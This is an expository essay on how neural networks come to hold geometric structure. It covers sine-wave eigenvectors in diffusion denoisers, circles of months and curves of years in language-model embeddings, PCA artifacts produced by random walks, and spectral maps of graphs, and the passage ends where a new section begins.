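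Images of disks gave a sharper test. Five numbers determine each image: two for the disk's position and one each for its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. The images therefore form a five-dimensional curved manifold. When the noise is weak, the best denoiser should keep exactly five patterns, one for each way of changing the image slightly, and remove everything else. The network's first five eigenvectors matched these patterns closely, but it also kept some wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and in the background, which contained only noise. As the noise got weaker, the network kept more of these extra patterns, and its error fell more slowly than it should have.

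So the network found the right leading subspace but also kept waves that aren't needed to represent the disks. The likely source of those waves is the architecture and the training procedure. Another experiment supports this. Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every face in the same scrambled order, which preserves all the information and would make no difference to PCA. The network's denoising became substantially worse, because a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels and the scrambling puts pixels from different parts of the face next to each other.

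### Diffusion transformers

If the waves come from the architecture, a different architecture might not produce them. In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing a U-Net with a diffusion transformer, the type of denoiser that many newer image generators use. The two networks needed the same amount of computation, and both worked directly on pixels. With 100,000 training images, the U-Net's eigenvectors were again wave-like. The transformer's were sparse and irregular with either 10 or 100,000 training images.

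The transformer still generalised at least as well as the U-Net. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the gap between its performance on training images and on new ones was smaller than the U-Net's. With 100,000, both gaps were small. A denoiser can therefore generalise without wave-like patterns, although they may still explain how U-Nets generalise.

It is less clear how different the two learned functions are. Two denoisers can give almost the same outputs and still have different Jacobians, because a ripple too small to affect the error can have steep slopes. The eigenvectors can also differ even when they span the same subspace. For an image of two pixels, the smooth pattern $(1,1)$ and the alternating pattern $(1,-1)$ span the same space as the single pixels $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and if the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the calculation could return either pair. Telling these cases apart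 would require comparing the subspaces with a measure such as CCA, not just comparing how the patterns look.

An and colleagues looked for another explanation of the transformer's success in its attention maps, which record how much each position in the image draws on every other position. With more training images, the maps became more local, so each pixel drew mainly on its surroundings. To test whether this locality matters, they limited the first 6 of 12 attention layers to small windows around each pixel. The gap between training and new images shrank on all six datasets. With 10,000 training images, the limit also brought the statistics of the generated pictures closer to those of real ones, but with 100,000 it made little difference or made the match slightly worse. A built-in preference for nearby pixels therefore seems to help most when there are too few training images for the network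 to learn that preference.

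## Why do months form circles and years form curves in language models?

In several language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. The vectors for historical years follow a smooth curve, and a linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives all three patterns from the simplified version of word2vec, whose word vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix $M^\star$. An entry of this matrix is positive if two words appear near each other more often than they would by chance. Finding the eigenvectors normally takes a computer, but a symmetry in how people write about months makes it possible to find them by hand.

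### Why equal intervals give sine waves

The key assumption is that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them. The pairs January and February, November and December, and December and January then all have the same entry in $M^\star$. Each row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is therefore the row above it shifted one place, which makes the table circulant.

The four seasons give a smaller example. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table is

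$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.1&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by $(1,0,-1,0)$ gives 0.9 times the same list, so this list has eigenvalue 0.9. The list $(0,1,0,-1)$ has the same eigenvalue, and the alternating list $(1,-1,1,-1)$ has eigenvalue 0.3. The constant list has eigenvalue 1.9, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average vector.

We get the word vectors by scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first two coordinates are $(0.67,0)$ for spring, $(0,0.67)$ for summer, $(-0.67,0)$ for autumn and $(0,-0.67)$ for winter, so the seasons go round a circle in order. The third coordinate is $0.27$ for spring and autumn and $-0.27$ for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. Three-dimensional plots of the months show the same shape.

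Replacing 0.4 and 0.1 with other numbers changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. Every circulant table of a given size has the same eigenvectors, which are waves that fit a whole number of cycles into the ring. To see this for the months, let $C(a)$ be the entry for an interval of $a$ months, and apply the table to a wave with $k$ cycles per year:

$$\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+a)}{12}=\left(\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{12}\right)\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}.$$

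The sine terms cancel because the entry for $a$ months forwards equals the entry for $a$ months backwards. This leaves the original wave multiplied by its eigenvalue. The corresponding sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and the two together trace a circle. Because the eigenvalues are equal, the theory doesn't determine where on the circle January falls.

The eigenvalues depend on how quickly the association fades. On Wikipedia it falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between two months. Karkada and colleagues represent the year as a ring of length 2, so that six months is a distance of 1, and let the association shrink as $e^{-\text{distance}/\sigma}$. They also add the contributions of earlier and later years, since an article that mentions April may be referring to the previous January or the next one. With many points on the ring, the wave with $n$ cycles per year has amplitude

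$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}},\qquad k_n=\pi n.$$

For $\sigma=1$, this gives $a_1=\sqrt{2/10.87}\approx0.43$ and $a_2=\sqrt{2/40.48}\approx0.22$. The once-a-year circle accounts for about 59% of the variance and the twice-a-year waves for about 16%. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows the circle, and a third component adds the saddle.

### Years, maps and linear probes

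Years don't wrap around, so their table isn't circulant even if the association between two years depends only on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues also solved this case, assuming the association decays exponentially with the interval. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies depend on the conditions at the two ends and are no longer whole numbers.

Suppose the dates run from $x=-1$ to $x=1$, again with $\sigma=1$. The first component is proportional to $\sin(2.03x)$, which rises through most of the period. The second is proportional to $\cos(3.29x)$ minus a constant, which is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotting the second against the first gives an arch. Later components have higher frequencies and smaller amplitudes, so they add ripples to the curve.

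Ripples also appear in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The researchers trained a probe to choose among 150 counts and found that six components held 82% of the variance in its weights. The probe's response for each count was strongest at that count, fell on either side, and rose slightly again further away. They call this "ringing" and attribute it to fitting a rippled curve into few dimensions. A sharp peak needs many frequencies, so a sum of only the lowest few overshoots.

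Places on a map have two coordinates and uneven spacing, so there is no formula for their eigenvectors. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that association decays exponentially with the distance between the states' centres, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors again vary slowly across the map.

A linear probe works even though the vectors lie on a curve, because it adds up their sine-wave components with suitable weights, and such a sum can approximate a straight line. On a ring, the first sine wave accounts for 61% of the variance of the coordinate $x$, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Karkada and colleagues prove that with $r$ components, the squared error falls at least as fast as roughly $1/r$ for a single coordinate and $1/\sqrt r$ for a map. Dates need fewer components than the bound suggests, because the first component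 for years doesn't have to jump from the end of the range back to the start. With $\sigma=1$, that component alone accounts for about 95% of the variance in the date.

Karkada and colleagues tested the bound on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training the probe on 60 years and testing it on another 60. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 components, the probe could fit all its training years exactly, and its error on the test years peaked. A penalty on large weights removed the peak.

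### Tests on Wikipedia and on Gemma

The word vectors in these tests came from factorising $M^\star$ for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, based on 2.7 billion words. For comparison, Karkada and colleagues took internal vectors from Gemma 2 2B, an open two-billion-parameter language model from Google. For the states they also used EmbeddingGemma, a smaller Google model that turns a piece of text into a single vector.

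Karkada and colleagues first checked the assumption of symmetry. The entries for pairs of different months closely followed the exponential curve, but the entries for a month with itself didn't. They point out that this mismatch adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which leaves the order of the waves unchanged. It does change their relative sizes, because the added amount is a larger fraction of a small eigenvalue. The entries for years fitted an exponential after a constant shift, which PCA largely removes.

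The months formed a circle and the years formed an open curve in both the Wikipedia vectors and Gemma. The state maps showed similar slow waves in all three kinds of vectors. When the researchers treated each of the 365 calendar dates as a single word, the higher frequencies appeared as predicted.

For the Wikipedia vectors, this mostly confirms that the text has the assumed symmetry, because the vectors come from the same matrix as the predictions. Gemma is a harder test, since it learned by next-token prediction and has many layers. However, that comparison relies mainly on how similar the plots look and covers only one fairly small language model.

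The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative amplitudes but usually not the overall scale. Its simplest form assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. If a model learns separate vectors for words and contexts, as word2vec does, the similarities between word vectors depend on the absolute values of all the eigenvalues, so computing the similarities requires the whole matrix and not just the 12 rows for the months.

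Some of the deviations have recognisable causes:

- The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years.
- "May" is out of place among the Wikipedia vectors because it is also a common verb, and the researchers left it out when they computed the principal components.
- Gemma reads years digit by digit, so it gives similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935.
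- Gemma's leading component for the states separates names of two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the rest. The researchers omitted it from their maps.

### Removing every pair of months

If the circle comes from how often months occur together, removing that information should make it vanish. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set every entry of $M^\star$ for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred near each other exactly as often as expected by chance. They left all other entries unchanged and computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors for the full vocabulary of 25,000 words.

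The months still formed a circle in the right order (again leaving out "May"). The inner products between the month vectors were close to the original co-occurrence values that the researchers had removed.

This happens because many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". These words still link the months to each other. The number of dimensions also matters. With 25,000 dimensions, the vectors could reproduce the altered table almost entry by entry, including the zeros. With 1,000, they can keep only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, including the wave shared by many seasonal words.

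Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each seasonal word a preferred time of year $t_i$, near which the word is more likely to appear. If words depend on each other only through the season, the PMI of two words depends only on the interval between their preferred times. The PMI table for all seasonal words is then circulant, and its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words.

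Suppose the PMI of two seasonal words is $0.5\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the interval between them as an angle around the year. For $N$ evenly spaced words, the once-a-year sine and cosine are eigenvectors of the PMI matrix, each with eigenvalue $N/4$. If the 12 months are the only seasonal words, this eigenvalue is 3, and deleting the PMI entries between months removes the circle. With 1,000 seasonal words, the eigenvalue is 250, and the nearest different eigenvalue is 250 away. Deleting the entries between months still changes the matrix by only 3 in spectral norm, so by a standard theorem the leading eigenvectors turn by at most about $3/250$, or roughly 0.01 radians.

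In a smaller experiment, the researchers factorised a table that contained only the months and ten strongly seasonal helper words, again with the entries for all pairs of months set to zero. The months still formed a circle. When the helper words were instead the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", the months lost their order. The reconstruction became more accurate as the researchers added more helper words, and it improved faster with seasonal words than with random ones. They selected the larger set of seasonal words by how strongly the words' vectors varied across the months, so the experiment shows that such words are enough to recover the circle, but not that they are typical of the vocabulary.

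Real words also vary in other ways, such as between singular and plural. Karkada and colleagues extended the model to include yes-or-no attributes, like those in Korchinski and colleagues' account of analogies. If the attributes and the season affect co-occurrence independently, their contributions to the PMI add, and the vectors represent them in perpendicular subspaces, so the circle of months remains intact.

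The ablation is good evidence about the cause of the circle in word embeddings. It also makes the theory harder to refute by deleting data, because someone would have to remove the seasonal signal from a large part of the vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues didn't retrain a language model to repeat the ablation.

### Other symmetries

Moving every month forward by the same interval is one kind of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any group of symmetries that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged and can move any word in a family to any other. The eigenvectors then come in sets, and each symmetry turns an eigenvector into a combination of eigenvectors from the same set. The group's irreducible representations describe these sets. For the months, the sets are the pairs of sine and cosine waves.

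The same reasoning explains the tie in the four-input example. The table stays the same if we swap cat with dog, car with van, or the animals with the vehicles, as long as we swap their contexts too. Swapping the animals with the vehicles turns the cat–dog function into the car–van function, so the two must have the same singular value. The animal–vehicle function at most changes sign under these swaps, so no other function has to share its singular value.

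Storan and colleagues first repeated the test on months with a different, much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in the table. The first four principal components matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

The second test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetries are transposition, which shifts all notes by the same number of semitones, and inversion, which turns major chords into minor ones. A table with exactly these symmetries needs only 19 different numbers instead of 300, yet it explained 82% of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

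In the leading plane of the resulting vectors, a shift of one semitone moves a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, and $7\times150$ degrees is three full turns minus 30 degrees, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours and the chords form the circle of fifths from music theory. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the vectors computed from the chorales. A similar pattern appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on sequences of chords, with a cosine of 0.91. Storan and colleagues derived the ChordBERT prediction from the similarities inside the network, so the test shows that the network has the symmetry but not that the symmetry came from the statistics of the music.

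The third test concerned stars and constellations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) had found that some language models represent 188 of them on a sphere, in positions that match the real sky. If association depends only on the angle between two objects, the eigenfunctions should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Apart from the constant, they start with three functions of degree 1, which are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, followed by five of degree 2 and seven of degree 3. The sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found would then correspond to only the first of these groups.

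Storan and colleagues looked for the later groups in the published vectors from Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. Degree 1 dominated the first four components, degree 2 the next four, and then degree 3 appeared. The first group had one more component than expected because the model also separates stars from constellations. The degrees appeared in the same order in five of the seven models they examined. The angle between objects explained only 49% of the variation in the similarities.

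To connect the sphere with text, they searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the co-occurrence of objects correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between them.

| Source | Objects | Degree 1: cosine with prediction | Shuffled objects | Degree 2: cosine with prediction | Shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 188 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
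| Four astronomy books | 39 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The degree-1 result for the books is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing books by that correlation selects for degree-1 structure. Degree 2 is a fairer test, and the books only narrowly beat the shuffled objects on it, whose 95th percentile was 0.35. Storan and colleagues attribute the difference between the books and the language model to the amount of text. In their simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as accurate as the model's. But quantity alone isn't enough. The Wikipedia sample was 130 times as large as the four books together and had no detectable correlation with the sky, mostly because constellation names have other meanings.

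### Random data also gives sine waves

The main objection to reading much into these shapes is that PCA produces sine waves from many kinds of data, including data with no pattern. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that when a point moves at random through a space with many dimensions, its path along each principal component approaches a cosine wave. Plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that oscillates at different rates in two directions. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* shows such a walk in 500 dimensions, in which the point seems to move steadily from left to right.

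The variances are also close to those in the theory of months. For a long random walk, the first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, compared with 59% and 16% for the first two pairs of waves on the ring with $\sigma=1$. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also solved the case of a walk pulled towards a fixed point with a strength proportional to its distance from that point. The variance of this walk's components has the same form as $a_n^2$, a constant divided by one plus a multiple of the squared frequency. The forms match because the similarity between two points on such a walk decays exponentially with the time between them, as Karkada and colleagues assume for months.

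This problem has come up repeatedly in other fields. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience, which arise when signals are smooth or shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example in which all neurons respond with the same pulse at slightly different delays. PCA then finds several wave-like components, although there is only one signal.

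The curve of years and the map of states also have precedents. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) found a horseshoe in votes from the US House of Representatives. It showed that such curves arise whenever the data have a hidden order and the method uses only local similarities, and analysed this with an exponential kernel. In population genetics, *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) explains that maps of principal components show periodic patterns whenever nearby populations are genetically similar. Researchers can mistake these patterns for traces of past migrations.

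PCA isn't given the order of the months, so a circle in calendar order shows that the vectors of neighbouring months are more similar than those of distant ones. In a random walk, this is guaranteed because each point starts from the previous one. For words, it is a property of the model that can fail to hold, as the experiment with number words shows. But all circulant tables have the same eigenvectors, so the circle doesn't show how quickly similarity falls as months get further apart. It also doesn't show that the similarity comes from word co-occurrence or that the model uses it. The additional waves don't each represent another concept, because a single variable, the time of year, produces all of them.

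Several of the other findings are stronger evidence. The relative amplitudes are informative because Karkada and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the text rather than from the vectors they wanted to explain. The kinks at the world wars, which a generic smooth curve wouldn't have, link the curve of years to a specific feature of Wikipedia. In Bach's chorales, the leading wave has five cycles per octave, whereas smooth variation with pitch would have produced a leading wave with one. The ablation is the strongest evidence because it changes the data and so tests the proposed cause directly.

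Independent measurements can also help show whether a feature of a PCA curve is meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports Lissajous-like curves from applying PCA to the training of small transformers. It treats a turning point as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar data followed the same trend.

The link to co-occurrence remains an extrapolation for language models. Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, and they acknowledge that a language model can adapt its vectors to the context. When Gemma receives only the word "May", its vector stays away from the circle of months in every layer. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the vector gets closer to the circle from layer to layer. Pairwise co-occurrence may explain why the circle exists,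 but a theory with one vector per word can't explain why context moves "May" towards it.

Researchers can test whether a network uses such a shape by changing its internal vectors and watching the output. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 article from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes such a test on a small network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The network's vectors for the car's positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along that curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. Moving the vector in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image on the way and sometimes made the car jump to an unrelated position.

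## Do language models build spectral maps of graphs?

Graphs allow a sharper test than months or cities do, because researchers choose the graph and can compute its eigenvectors in advance. They have either trained a model to memorise a graph in its weights or given an already trained model the graph only in its prompt. In both cases, the model's internal vectors came to resemble a map drawn with the graph's eigenvectors. But the evidence that the map captures distances across the whole graph, and that the model uses it, is much stronger for graphs memorised in the weights.

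### A map made of eigenvectors

Suppose we give each node $i$ of a graph a number $x_i$. The Dirichlet energy of the list measures how much the numbers differ between neighbours:

$$E(x)=\sum_{\text{edges }ij}(x_i-x_j)^2=x^\top Lx,\qquad L=D-A.$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of neighbours, the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of edges at each node, and $L$ is the graph Laplacian. Among lists of length 1, the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues have the lowest energy, and each eigenvalue equals the energy of its eigenvector. For four nodes in a row, the eigenvectors are:

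| Numbers at nodes 1 to 4 | Energy |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 | 3.41 |

The constant list contains no information about the graph, but the next one orders the nodes. A 4×4 grid has two eigenvectors with energy 0.59, one that varies only from left to right and one that varies only from top to bottom. Using them as the nodes' coordinates gives a drawing of the grid, called a spectral embedding. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the drawing is just as valid.

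### Memorising a graph in the weights

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length branch out from a central root. Each node is an arbitrary token. Some training examples are single edges, which together cover the whole graph in both directions. Others give the model a leaf, the last node of a path, and train it to output the full path from the root. The researchers used 75% of the paths for the second kind of example and tested the models on the leaves of the rest.

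The first step from the root is the hard part, since each later node follows from the one before. To choose it, a model seemingly has to trace the path backwards from the leaf without writing anything down. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task in 2024 to make next-token training fail. When the graph is in the prompt, transformers do no better than chance, even with two paths of five nodes.

The same kind of model succeeded when the graph was stored in its weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Both predicted the first step for unseen leaves with up to 100% accuracy, where a guess among 10,000 paths would almost always be wrong. This worked even when the path examples trained the models only on the first step. On harder graphs that branch at every node, a transformer still beat chance,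 but it did much worse when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

The researchers explain this success by contrasting two ways to store a graph. In associative memory, each node $u$ has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, roughly perpendicular to all the others, and a separate matrix $W$ records the edges. The score for going from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v),$$

which is high for neighbours and near zero for all other pairs. In geometric memory, the score is simply $\Phi(u)^\top\Phi(v)$, so the arrangement of the vectors has to encode the graph. Suppose each of the four nodes in a row has a single coordinate, taken from the second list in the table. Node 1 then scores 0.18 with node 2, −0.18 with node 3 and −0.43 with node 4. The scores fall with distance, even though no training example pairs node 1 with node 3 or 4.

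With a lookup table, a model must combine one lookup per edge to find the first step, and it gets no feedback on the intermediate lookups. With an embedding that groups the nodes of each path together, it only has to find the neighbour of the root whose vector is most similar to the leaf's. In the trained models, the vectors of a leaf and of the first node on its path were indeed more similar than those of nodes on different paths. When the researchers froze the token vectors at their random starting values, a transformer failed the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

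### Why not a lookup table?

The models learn a map even though a lookup table would fit the edges just as well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that four obvious explanations for this fail.

The grouping also appeared in models trained only on single edges, so it doesn't require path-finding examples. With further training on first steps, such a model briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before getting worse again.

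The models form a map despite having enough capacity for a lookup table. On small graphs, networks with frozen token vectors memorised every edge with a single trainable matrix. When the token vectors were trainable, a map appeared even in a network with 512 dimensions for 15 nodes and no penalty on large weights.

The lookup table is also easier to find. With frozen vectors, gradient descent built it in two steps, while the map took 100 steps or more. Finally, the map isn't clearly simpler. The lookup table needs weights with a norm of about $\sqrt{|E|}$ for $|E|$ edges, and the map needs at least about $\sqrt{|V|}$ for $|V|$ nodes. A ring has as many edges as nodes, and a path-star graph has one fewer edge than nodes. Storing edges in both directions can add a small constant factor, but the gap doesn't grow with the size of the graph.

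The arguments about supervision and capacity are convincing. The argument about speed is less direct, because the researchers timed the lookup table in a network that couldn't learn a map, so the two were never both possible in the same run. The argument about simplicity covers only two measures, and the researchers acknowledge that another, such as the flatness of the loss around the solution, might favour the map.

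Their experiments also show that the starting weights matter. On a 15-node ring, a network learned a map when the entries of its token vectors started with a typical size of 0.02. When the entries started at about 1 and the learning rate was low, it learned a lookup table. With a higher learning rate or a strong weight penalty, it learned a map again. This resembles linear networks, where small starting weights lead the network to learn the strongest components first. The parallel is imperfect because learning a lookup table also requires the weights to move a long way, which they don't do in the lazy regime.

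### Cross-entropy without a limit on rank

To study the map on its own, Noroozizadeh and colleagues turned to Node2Vec, a method that gives each node a vector so that nearby nodes have large inner products. Their version trains on single edges with cross-entropy and uses the same vectors for inputs and outputs. With one row of $V$ per node, the scores form the table $VV^\top$, which has no separate matrix to hold a lookup table. Each small training step changes $V$ by a multiple of $CV$, where

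$$C=(D^{-1}A-P)+(D^{-1}A-P)^\top.$$

Here $D^{-1}A$ contains the true probabilities of moving from each node to each other node, and $P$ contains the model's.

If the starting vectors are long and nearly perpendicular, each node's highest score is with itself, so $P$ is close to the identity matrix. On a ring of 15 nodes, $C$ then has an eigenvalue of $2\cos(2\pi k/15)-2$ for a wave with $k$ cycles. This is $-0.17$ for the slowest wave and $-3.96$ for the fastest, so training shrinks every wave, but shrinks the fastest at about 23 times the rate of the slowest. As the vectors become less perpendicular, $P$ spreads out and the eigenvalues of $C$ rise towards zero. Those of the slowest waves reach zero first, so these waves stop shrinking while the others continue to shrink.

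After training on small graphs, $V$ contained only a few slow eigenvectors, and $C$ was close to zero on exactly those eigenvectors. On the ring and the grid, the model used only two of its 100 dimensions. Earlier theories obtained such low-rank solutions by limiting the number of dimensions, penalising large weights or stopping early. Longer training removes weaker components in these experiments, whereas it adds them in the word2vec-like model.

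For the 15-node ring, we can check the end point by hand. It is a circle of radius about 2.5, on which $C$ is zero for the slowest wave and negative for every faster one. The loss is convex in the table of inner products, so this circle is the global optimum, however many dimensions are available. There, the model gives each neighbour a probability of about 24% instead of the true 50%, and gives about 40% to staying at the same node, which never happens in the data. It can't avoid this error, because a vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other vector of the same length. So for the ring, the shared vectors keep the rank low by ruling out tables with negative eigenvalues. They also keep the scores finite, whereas the scores grow without limit in Zhao and colleagues' theory of next-token prediction, where contexts and tokens have separate vectors.

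For other graphs, the argument is informal and assumes that softmax leaves the eigenvectors nearly unchanged, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observe but can't prove. They also find that very long training can make the constant vector dominate, so early stopping may still be necessary.

Models with separate input and output vectors, or with more layers, can represent negative eigenvalues. Their maps often zigzag, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. This pattern lowers the score a model gives to an edge from a node to itself, and it usually disappears when the training data include such an edge for every node. An SVD also ranks zigzag patterns highly, because it ignores the sign of an eigenvalue. Models with separate vectors are therefore closer to the SVD than models that use the same vectors for input and output, which are closer to the low eigenvectors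 of the graph Laplacian.

On the same small graphs, the transformers' maps were less orderly than Node2Vec's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers combine the map with a partial lookup table, but they have no general way to measure the mixture in a deep network. They also don't explain why a network that could store a lookup table develops a map at all. The Node2Vec analysis can't explain this, because Node2Vec has no ordinary lookup table as an alternative. Theories of matrix completion don't obviously apply either, because the training data contain every edge. All the evidence so far comes from artificial graphs and fairly small models trained from scratch.

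### A graph that appears only in the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether an already trained language model forms such a map while processing a prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. The prompt was a random walk on the grid, written as a sequence of words, and the model had to continue it. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. For each word, they averaged the model's internal vectors over the last 50 tokens, and they applied PCA to the 16 averages.

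With enough context, the first two components showed the grid. The researchers also arranged words in a ring and used random pairs of neighbours as the prompt. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their meanings would suggest. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, as in the ring. When the words were the days of the week in a shuffled order, the first two components still showed the normal week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring.

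The Dirichlet energy of the vectors fell as the context grew, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues therefore propose that the model in effect minimises this energy. They show that if $\sigma_k$ and $u_k$ are the singular values and left singular vectors of the table $H$ of word vectors, then

$$E(H)=\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,E(u_k).$$

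If the first few singular values have fixed, unequal minimums, total energy is lowest when the largest singular value is paired with the lowest-energy list, the second largest with the next list, and so on. PCA then removes the constant list and gives the spectral embedding. Without those minimums, all the vectors could shrink to zero, and the theory doesn't explain what prevents this in a language model.

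The first two components closely matched the eigenvectors predicted by the spectral embedding, with cosines of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice. The model's grid was also wider in the middle than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting the central words more often, but the spectral embedding has the same shape anyway. In the four-node example, successive coordinates are 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38 apart.

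### One round of averaging

A much simpler process can also produce the map. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) starts from two known kinds of attention head, the transformer components that move information between positions. A previous-token head copies information from the preceding token. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and attends to the token that followed each one. Together they form an induction circuit, which predicts "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. In a random walk on the graph, any word that followed the current word earlier must be one of its neighbours, so this rule gives valid answers without any map.

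To test this, Arditi switched off heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much probability the model gave to valid next words on the grid.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Switching off the induction heads left the grid visible in the PCA plot, but switching off the previous-token heads destroyed it. Arditi suggests that the map is a by-product of the previous-token heads. They mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, so a word's average vector contains some of each neighbour's vector. Arditi simulated this by giving the 16 words random vectors and adding to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA showed the grid after this single step.

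One step is enough because averaging amplifies the slowest waves most. On a ring, the eigenvectors of $D^{-1}A$ are waves, and averaging multiplies the variance along a wave with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $(1+\lambda)^2$. For ten words in a ring, this factor is 3.27 for the two slowest waves, 1.71 for the next two and 0 for the alternating one. The two slowest waves then hold about 60% of the variance, so PCA draws a ring. Averaging also brings neighbours closer together relative to other words, which lowers the Dirichlet energy after adjusting for the overall spread. Local similarity is enough to produce a global picture, as with the sine waves that PCA finds in random walks, so neither the plot nor the falling energy shows that the model has computed distances across the graph.

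Comparing distant words could distinguish the two explanations. After one round of averaging, two words share something only if they are at most two steps apart, so words three steps apart are as dissimilar as words six steps apart. A true map would place the second pair further apart. The path-star results pass a test of this kind, because a leaf and the first node of its path have similar vectors even though they are at least three steps apart.

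Averaging doesn't explain everything about the prompt experiments. Previous-token heads work from the start of a text, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words. Park and colleagues averaged over at most the last 50 tokens, so the delay isn't just due to a growing number of samples. Real heads also transform what they copy and act in many layers, which could spread information further than one step.

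Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both processes operate. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. Both shapes appeared in the model's vectors, in perpendicular subspaces, whereas they would expect copying to produce a single blend. They have not yet compared these subspaces with the graphs' eigenvectors, so this evidence rests largely on plots. Their measure of normalised Dirichlet energy also rose instead of falling as expected, from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens, though both values are below the 1.07 or so that unrelated vectors on a 16-word ring would give.

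They also replaced the model's final internal vector for a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt. The model then preferred the grid's neighbours, including some that had never followed the current word in the ring prompt. This doesn't rule out copying, because the replacement vector came from a prompt where those neighbours could have followed that word. Adding a general "grid minus ring" direction is a better test, because they computed it from other prompts. This recovered about 45% of the difference in preference, while random directions had almost no effect. The result suggests that the model has some representation of which graph it is in, but not that it uses a spectral map to choose the next word.

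### Can the models use the map?

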